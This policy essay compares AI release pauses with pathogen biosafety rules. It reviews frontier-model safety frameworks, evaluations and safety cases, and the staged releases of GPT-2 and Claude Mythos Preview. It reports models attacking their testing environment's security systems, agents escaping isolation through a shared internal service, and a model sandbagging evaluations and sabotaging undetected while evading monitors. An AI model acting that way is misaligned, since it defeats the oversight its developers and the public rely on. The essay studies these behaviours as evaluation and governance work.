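People have also carried pathogens out of laboratories on purpose. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security did not need to withstand sophisticated insiders. The misuse it feared at that level involved many people using an unguarded model, and a few employees able to steal the weights did not add much to that risk. The anthrax letters suggest that this reasoning is safe only while one person with a stolen model cannot do catastrophic damage.

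After the Birmingham case, governments improved their laboratories and, over the next few years, destroyed or handed over their smallpox stocks until only two sites, one American and one Soviet, officially held the virus. The AI equivalent would be a limit on how many companies may possess a model of a given capability, which a release pause does not impose.

### Regulated virology and self-regulated AI

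The virologist Angela Rasmussen used the comparison against the AI companies in October 2026. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the year's AI incidents as a series of virus leaks. A novel virus escapes from "Lab 1" and infects a competing laboratory. Another reaches Europe, and Lab 1 admits this only when its competitor is about to report it. A later leak infects the government of Australia. "Lab 2" also has leaks, and Labs 3 and 4 then announce theirs. After each episode, an imaginary member of the public asks with growing alarm for an investigation, outside oversight and stricter laws.

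Rasmussen was answering people in AI who say that virologists cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. She wrote that institutions, local and federal authorities and sometimes international bodies regulate virologists. She is largely right. A US laboratory that wants to hold one of the most dangerous listed agents must register with the federal government, which vets its staff, inspects it and can suspend its work. AI developers need no such registration to train a frontier model.

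The satire does exaggerate the incidents. A leaked virus can spread from host to host for years, but a model can break into a computer without copying its weights there. For over a decade, other biologists have also disputed Rasmussen's claim that virologists do not take catastrophic risks and are not allowed to. International oversight is also limited. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* points to the need for an authoritative international institution to register maximum-containment laboratories and oversee extremely risky research.

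Some heads of such laboratories want less government involvement than Rasmussen describes. Dave Franz, who commanded the US Army's infectious disease institute, and James Le Duc, who directed the Galveston National Laboratory, argued that the leaders of each research organisation should be responsible for safety. Their case, summarised in the American Society for Microbiology's *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway*, relied on the long record of safe work at high-containment laboratories. AI executives make a similar argument when they say that the people who build models understand them best, but they have a much shorter record to cite.

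### Gain-of-function research

The discussion so far has been about how to contain a hazard that already exists. Gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous, raised the question of whether to create the hazard at all.

The dispute became public in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The argument was at first mainly about publication. A US advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, then changed its advice, and both papers appeared in 2012. In some ways, releasing a model is more like publishing a method than like a virus leak, because both deliberately give an ability to anyone equipped to use it. But the laboratories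 would still have had the virus if the papers had been withheld, and critics soon turned to the experiments themselves.

In the summer of 2014, CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. That October, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that made influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more virulent.

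Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, argued for going further in *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent* (Scientific American, February 2015). He wrote that an accident with most dangerous pathogens threatens the people in the laboratory, and that society accepts that a few of them may die doing necessary work. But a new flu strain that is both deadly and contagious, he argued, puts the whole world at risk. He cited preliminary estimates that a year of such research in one laboratory carries a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, which could kill millions.

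Those small chances add up. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the probability of at least one pandemic would be between about 1% and 10%. If a pandemic killed one million people, each laboratory-year would cause an average of 100 to 1,000 deaths.

Supporters of the research replied that it would help the world prepare, for instance by showing which natural strains to make vaccines against before they spread. Lipsitch doubted this, arguing that scientists could not reliably tell from a virus's genes how contagious it would be, that they sampled few of the strains circulating in animals, and that their methods had never identified a pandemic strain in advance. He also argued that a government could spend the same money on safer research into these pathogens. But he thought that some of the work the pause covered, such as adapting SARS and MERS viruses to laboratory animals, might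 be justifiable.

The government did not take his advice. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a federal panel began to review proposals one by one. After COVID-19, the White House required special review for a wider range of studies, though not as wide as an earlier proposal would have covered, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported. President Trump ordered federal funding suspended in May 2025, and in July 2026 his administration replaced the 2024 rules with something close to what Lipsitch had wanted.

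The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It defines this as work that could significantly harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Work that has only the potential to produce such an outcome may go ahead if an independent body first reviews and recommends it. Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition of dangerous research must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

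Microbiologists objected that the ban could itself lead to deaths. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the ban's broad definitions would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Lipsitch himself was unsure what the government had done, and said in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

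### A case for limiting development?

If every laboratory stopped working on Ebola, the virus would still exist in the forests of central Africa, and doctors would be worse prepared for it. A frontier model does not exist until a company trains it, so in that respect it is much more like the altered bird flu. People who invoke biology to support a release pause are therefore using the wrong comparison. Lipsitch thought containment fails often enough that some things are not worth making, so he did not propose that scientists keep making new flu strains in containment.

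It does not follow that companies should stop training models. Lipsitch based his conclusion on his judgement that the experiments had little public health benefit and that safer research could replace them. Frontier models are already useful in medicine, mathematics and software, and older or narrower systems could replace only some of that work. Lipsitch's rough estimate of the risk also drew on experience of laboratory accidents. A similar estimate for a training run would be hard to produce because AI has no comparable history and new models may behave differently from current ones.

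A particular flu strain may never arise if nobody engineers it, but if one AI company declines to train a particular model, a rival may build something similar within months. Anthropic made this argument for loosening its own commitments. Such competition is a reason to prefer limits that bind every developer, whether they restrict training or release.

The 2026 policy's treatment of work that is only potentially dangerous is probably its most useful part for AI. Under a similar rule, a developer would assess a large training run before starting it and submit the plan to independent reviewers. If the model unexpectedly showed a dangerous ability, the developer would stop and tell a regulator within a day. Most development would continue, but the rule would treat training itself as risky, whereas a release pause checks a model only after it exists.

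Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, took a similar middle position in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He called that summer's AI break-ins the technology's own "lab leaks" and blamed the government for funding gain-of-function work without adequate safeguards. But he did not want the government to take "that same extreme approach" to AI by banning the work. He asked for mandatory incident reporting, for federal rules on AI cyber threats to cover systems that companies use only internally, and for a way to set the pace of development, though he thought pacing would be futile unless China did the same.

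A government that wanted to go as far with AI as the United States has with pathogens would need a different policy tool. The 2026 policy works by withholding federal money. It does not ban privately funded experiments, and private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, including the development of software that can design new biological agents.

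## What safety checks could decide when a model is released?

AI developers discover many of a model's dangers only by testing it, so a release pause that ends when the model passes its safety checks is only as effective as those checks. In outline, the developer names a harm, decides how capable a model would have to be to cause it, and tests the model. The developer then tests the safeguards, argues in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and gives someone the authority to refuse release.

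OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example because the company publicly applied it to a model called Astra in August and September 2026. The latest published version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August, it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment, but it had not published a new version by early December.

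### Naming the harm and setting a threshold

OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company sets thresholds for a capability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such a harm. The harm must also not have been feasible with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of capability currently qualify, and each has two thresholds.

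| Capability | High: the model can... | Critical: the model can... |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
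| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If a model is rated High, OpenAI must secure it during development and cannot deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A High rating in cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development and halt further work until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. A High rating can therefore pause release, and a Critical rating can also pause development.

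Most of the harms that worried people in 2023 fall outside this scheme. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and dealt with it through usage rules and investigations instead. By contrast, Google DeepMind announced a threshold that September for models that someone could use to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI's companion framework covers manipulation and starts at a much lower level of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation there as exploratory. It expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand, and a company that shares this view can't make release depend on a manipulation test.

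### Testing the model

A dangerous-capability evaluation should show what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. If the company planned to publish the weights, testers would also need to retrain the model, as an attacker could.

OpenAI first runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The tests for biological weapons cover the information a person would need at five stages, from the first idea to release of the biological agent, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order what it calls a deep dive, which may involve outside experts or trials in a real laboratory.

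Astra's cybersecurity tests went through both steps. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had not shown that Astra was that capable, but the companion framework allows it to treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule this out. This places the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, as supporters of a release pause want.

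Firmer evidence came over the next few weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. When experts then had it attack a hardened browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

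Astra's perfect score on the original test showed little about its abilities, since it might have remembered the answers and the test couldn't measure ability beyond a perfect score. The experts' working attacks were much better evidence. If the experts had failed to build one, that would have been weaker evidence that Astra lacked the ability, because another team with more time or better tools might have succeeded.

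### Testing the safeguards

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to show that using it won't lead to severe harm. OpenAI does this in a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the protections against each possibility, how well those protections work, and what risk remains. If the concern is malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It might also argue that the model is unlikely to cause severe harm by misbehaving, because it reliably follows instructions or lacks the permissions to do serious damage.

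OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Sol had refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate alone can't justify release, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation doesn't give Astra's actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further protections behind the refusals, including software that screens requests and investigators who look for suspicious accounts.

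OpenAI also released Astra in stages, restricting its most dangerous abilities more than the rest. A small group of testers got first access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and vetted defenders were to get access next. Ordinary users got a more restrictive version, and the company warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI tested the models for misbehaviour using what it calls honeypots. It gave them extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, as models had done in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but its strength depends partly on whether Astra would behave the same way outside a test and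 partly on the number of trials. With 100 independent trials and no failures, for example, the true failure rate could still be around 3%.

### The safety case and the decision

A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's main claim to a particular context of deployment, so a case for use by the developer's staff would not cover public release. For a model with strong hacking skills, the main claim might be that its public version will not enable severe cyberattacks. The developer would support this with narrower claims, such as "attackers cannot reliably get past the refusals" and "we will detect those who do", each backed by test results. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim instead of judging many separate test scores.

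*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. Companies have partly adopted the idea. Flynn and colleagues wrote that DeepMind reviews a safety case before an external launch once a model reaches a relevant "critical capability level". It also does so before large-scale internal deployment if the model could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026 DeepMind added a lower set of levels to catch less extreme risks sooner.

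OpenAI now thinks that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. Aircraft engineers can rely on the known strength of aluminium, but AI developers do not yet have much equivalent knowledge about how a model will behave in a new situation.

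Anthropic no longer sets fixed levels for future models and also relies on argument. OpenAI and DeepMind still name thresholds in advance, which makes it harder for them to ignore a worrying result. But a threshold determines only when a company must argue that its safeguards are sufficient. Someone at each of the three companies still has to judge that argument.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, makes the first assessment. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. Management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Other companies have similar arrangements. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reported that Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, while DeepMind relied on internal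 safety councils.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has described release as a series of decisions. 日本時事新聞 reported that the reviews before staff use and before public release must each assess both the model and its safeguards. Before staff use, testers check whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and they replay records of real work from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the model would have behaved. They also assess how easily people can monitor the model. For instance, a model that writes down an intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

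Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, attacks the model with automated tools and reviews warnings from employees' use of it. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Having employees use the model first lets the company learn from months of real work before the public has access. But if the review before staff use missed a danger, the first people exposed to it are employees and anyone whose systems the model can reach from inside the company.

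Astra reached the public on 3 September, four weeks after OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company had expected to update its framework before any model got that far, but the published version still had no detailed standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI described the new requirements in a series of posts instead, and it seems to have written much of the standard while the first model that had to meet it was awaiting release. A standard written under those conditions gives outsiders less assurance than one fixed beforehand, although this does not show that the standard was too low, and OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's training and release to meet it. The company also abandoned the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, which shows that its checks can stop a release.

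### A worked example with invented figures

Even honest and competent testers make mistakes, and a small error rate matters more when companies release many models. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of new models are unsafe to release, and that the checks catch 80% of the unsafe models but wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are unsafe. The checks catch 40 of them and miss 10. Of the 950 safe models, 95 fail and 855 pass. So 865 models pass, and 10 of those are unsafe:

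10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

The checks have cut the risk per release from 5% to about 1.2%. Over ten releases, if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model is unsafe is

1 − (1 − 0.0116)^10 ≈ 11%.

The checks also hold back 135 models, of which 95, or about 70%, are safe. A company that knows this will be tempted to treat a failure as a false alarm. It might make a few changes and retest, which is reasonable if the changes fix the problem. If they don't, and each attempt gives an unsafe model an independent 20% chance of passing, about 49% of unsafe models will pass within three attempts.

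The table shows how changing one assumption affects the results. The last row adds a second team that catches half of the unsafe models the first team missed and wrongly fails 10% of the safe models.

| Invented assumptions | Chance that a released model is unsafe | Chance of at least one in ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 5% | 40% |
| Checks as described above | 1.2% | 11% |
| Checks catch only 40% of unsafe models | 3.4% | 29% |
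| 20% of new models are unsafe, not 5% | 5.3% | 42% |
| Each model gets up to three attempts | 2.5% | 22% |
| A second, independent team also tests | 0.6% | 6% |

The fourth row is perhaps the most worrying for a release pause. If models become more dangerous while the checks stay the same, a model that has passed in 2027 could be riskier than an untested model was in 2025. Nobody knows the real figures, and "unsafe" is a matter of degree. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because one company's models share training methods and testers tend to miss the same problems. If the average error rate stayed the same, correlated errors would make it less likely that at least one of the ten models is unsafe, but more likely that several are.

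### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested could mislead its testers by deliberately doing badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or by behaving better than it would in real use. The checks would then catch a smaller share of unsafe models.

The results for Astra are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It was also less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that it can evade the monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

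In these trials, people had told Astra to evade detection. OpenAI's other tests found that it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions when left to itself, and the company released it partly on that basis. But a model able to deceive its testers could also produce reassuring results on those tests. The evidence that Astra behaves well therefore deserves somewhat less weight than it would for a model without that ability, though this is not evidence that Astra was deceiving anyone.

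Testers can respond by making tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI tested Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and it received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Replayed work is probably harder to recognise as a test than an artificial puzzle. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses awareness of testing as a problem for fixed sets of tests. It adds monitoring during training and staff use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. For hidden abilities, OpenAI allows the cruder remedy of assuming that the model is as capable as the upper end of a cautious estimate. This works even if the model fools the testers, but it will also hold back some harmless models.

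### Abilities that appear after the tests

A model's abilities also depend on how people use it. Customers connect it to new tools and share better ways of prompting it, and a developer can't try all of these in advance. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and plans to reassess as methods improve.

A test of one copy of a model is also weak evidence about what thousands of copies could do together. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI had set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. In the Hugging Face case, agents that should have been isolated from one another wrote files to an internal software service and used it as a message board, then reached the internet through the same service. OpenAI discovered this because of a security incident, not a test score.

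A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep testing it after release and withdraw access if something alarming turns up. A safety case for such a model can count the ability to withdraw it as one of the safeguards. The same case would fail for a model with open weights, because the developer can't take back copies that others have downloaded.

### Developers who judge their own work

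OpenAI's advisory group assesses the evidence, but managers who are also responsible for revenue can reject its advice. The company's Preparedness Framework gives them discretion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, but said it was "not much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards barely specified the level of assurance required. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and conclude, by its own assessment, that it was not meaningfully adding to the overall risk.

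The people who carry out the checks also work for the company. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Board oversight may not compensate for weak internal checks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, saw early signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the company as closely as its agreements with two state attorneys general intended. The coalition suspected that the nonprofit lacked the necessary staff and access. It admitted that much of the relevant information was not public, so its claims are a reason for concern more than a finding.

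Self-assessment also has advantages. Employees know the model best, can test it throughout training and do not have to negotiate for access. OpenAI itself published the unflattering results about Astra's ability to evade monitoring, which outsiders would have struggled to discover without its help.

### What outside evaluators add

An outside team has less reason to want the model released and may think of attacks that the developer did not. In the last row of the table, a second team roughly halves the remaining risk, but only because its mistakes are independent of the first team's. If both teams use similar tests that the model can detect, the second team will add much less.

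Access for outside testers is the main practical problem. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings them in when it judges that a deployment warrants outside testing and when suitable testers are available. It went further in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

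Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even restricted access is useful if evaluators can publish their findings and report what the company would not let them see, but they still could not stop a release. A government body could have that power, and OpenAI itself has asked governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before deployment. Such a body would need staff as skilled as the developer's and enough time with the model before launch.

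### Can a model meet the condition "until it is safe"?

Testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous, but no number of clean results proves that it is safe. A company that promised to wait for proof of safety would never release anything, while a promise to wait until it felt confident would let it release whenever it liked. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is closer to the second promise than it looks, because the company also decides what is sufficient.

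A workable release condition has to specify the harm, who will get access, and what evidence is required. For example, a developer could promise to offer a model through its API once two outside teams had each spent 500 hours trying to get the model, with its safeguards on, to produce a working attack on a well-defended system, and both had failed. A model could either pass or fail that test. Someone still has to decide whether to require 500 hours or 5,000, and testing can't settle that because it depends on how much risk the public should bear.

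Companies have so far been reluctant to set such numbers. In late November or early December 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers show adequate safeguards before exceeding a series of capability limits, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal left open both the first limit and how a developer would pass the check. This reluctance is partly justified, because a number set today may not suit next year's models, and developers may train their models to pass a known test. Regulators could address both problems by setting the level of risk they will accept and letting independent testers change the tests.

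The condition should also lapse when circumstances change. In its companion framework, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a risk acceptable and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail. Obvious examples would be a new jailbreak that works on most requests or a decision to publish the weights, which would let users remove the model's refusals. If the weights were to be published, the developer would have to show that the model could not cause the harm even without its protections.

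## What happened when companies held models back?

Three cases give the best evidence so far on whether a release pause works. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in both cases because the company feared misuse. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was unhappy with the model's own behavior.

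### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue any text a user gave it, often for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and published only the smallest when it announced the model in February 2019. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) noted that OpenAI also withheld code and training data. OpenAI then released a larger version about every three months.

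| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions. Other research partners studied GPT-2 before the full release. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. Staging the release by size let the company watch what people did with a weaker model before it published a stronger one, which a company can't do if it keeps its only version in the laboratory.

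OpenAI's partners found some reasons for concern. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their ideologies. But GPT-2's credibility score rose by 0.65 between the second and third versions and by only 0.19 between the third and fourth. OpenAI took the smaller increase as a reason to publish the fourth version, since it would add little to what people could already do.

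OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the text from the largest version, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. If 1% of articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the articles people wrote, it would flag about 59 out of 1,000 articles, including about 50 written by people.

By November OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse", according to its report. By then, however, the company no longer controlled access to a model of that size, and the last ten weeks of the delay served mostly to demonstrate staged release to other developers. On 22 August, two days after the third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. They had rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In September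 the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had appeared since August, but said it had kept to its plan to give other developers a "test case of a full staged release process".

Many researchers disliked the plan from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Later assessments were more favorable. Solaiman, who led the work on OpenAI's 2019 report, wrote in 2023 that the staged release had caused debate but that other researchers still recommended the tactic.

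*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats OpenAI's aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It supports staged release but warns that when the developer chooses who gets early access, auditors may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose instead. OpenAI had no such board in 2019, and Anthropic had none when it picked its partners in 2026.

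If OpenAI had published everything in February 2019, probably little would have gone wrong. People hardly misused the smaller versions that were already public, and no notable disinformation campaign followed the full release. GPT-2 also tended to drift off topic, so a propagandist would still have needed people to edit its output. None of this was certain in February, and OpenAI lost little by waiting because it was not selling GPT-2. The main drawback came later, when people remembered the warning as a false alarm.

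### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without offering it to the public. The general-purpose model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which turn flaws into working attacks. Commenters on Reddit soon brought up GPT-2 and asked whether this was marketing too, InfoQ (2026) reported. The software developer Simon Willison took the opposite view on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He pointed to the thousands of serious flaws the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

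Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it announced about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before using the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week after announcing the expansion, and nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same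 class to the public.

Outside tests supported the company's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it a step up in a field where models were already improving quickly. Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks.

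### How much did Glasswing fix?

Within a few weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla had the clearest success, fixing 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. But most partners didn't publish their repairs, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws they had fixed.

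The public figures are better for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious. If the 62.4% rate held for the rest, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

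Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. It was early, since a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and maintainers normally had 90 days before Anthropic made it public. But finding flaws had become easier much faster than fixing them had, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic public relations move and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

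People argued about the numbers all year. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, with only 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. By its count, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes over two months.

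VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, was probably too harsh. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 217 covered only flaws with a particular status in the records. Anthropic (2026) counted every flaw for which a maintainer had published a repair. On 2 November it reported that maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed to 680 projects, up from 421 in September. That increase of about 208 in two months is much better than 15, but maintainers had still patched only about one in eight of the flaws they knew about.

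The count of two exploited flaws is also weaker evidence than VulnCheck suggests, because attackers exploit only a small share of catalogued flaws anyway. A programme that got flaws fixed in time would also leave few to exploit.

The quality of the reports varied too. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an earlier VulnCheck post (Garrity, 2026), compared Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings for the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, examined five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos Preview and confirmed only one, of low severity. They later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a free scanning service that Anthropic had opened in October to any open-source project.

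Human checking remained the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. At some projects' request, the new service sent its reports straight to their maintainers, which moved much of the checking to these volunteers.

### Was the danger overstated?

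The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs and that people had often confused: finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it.

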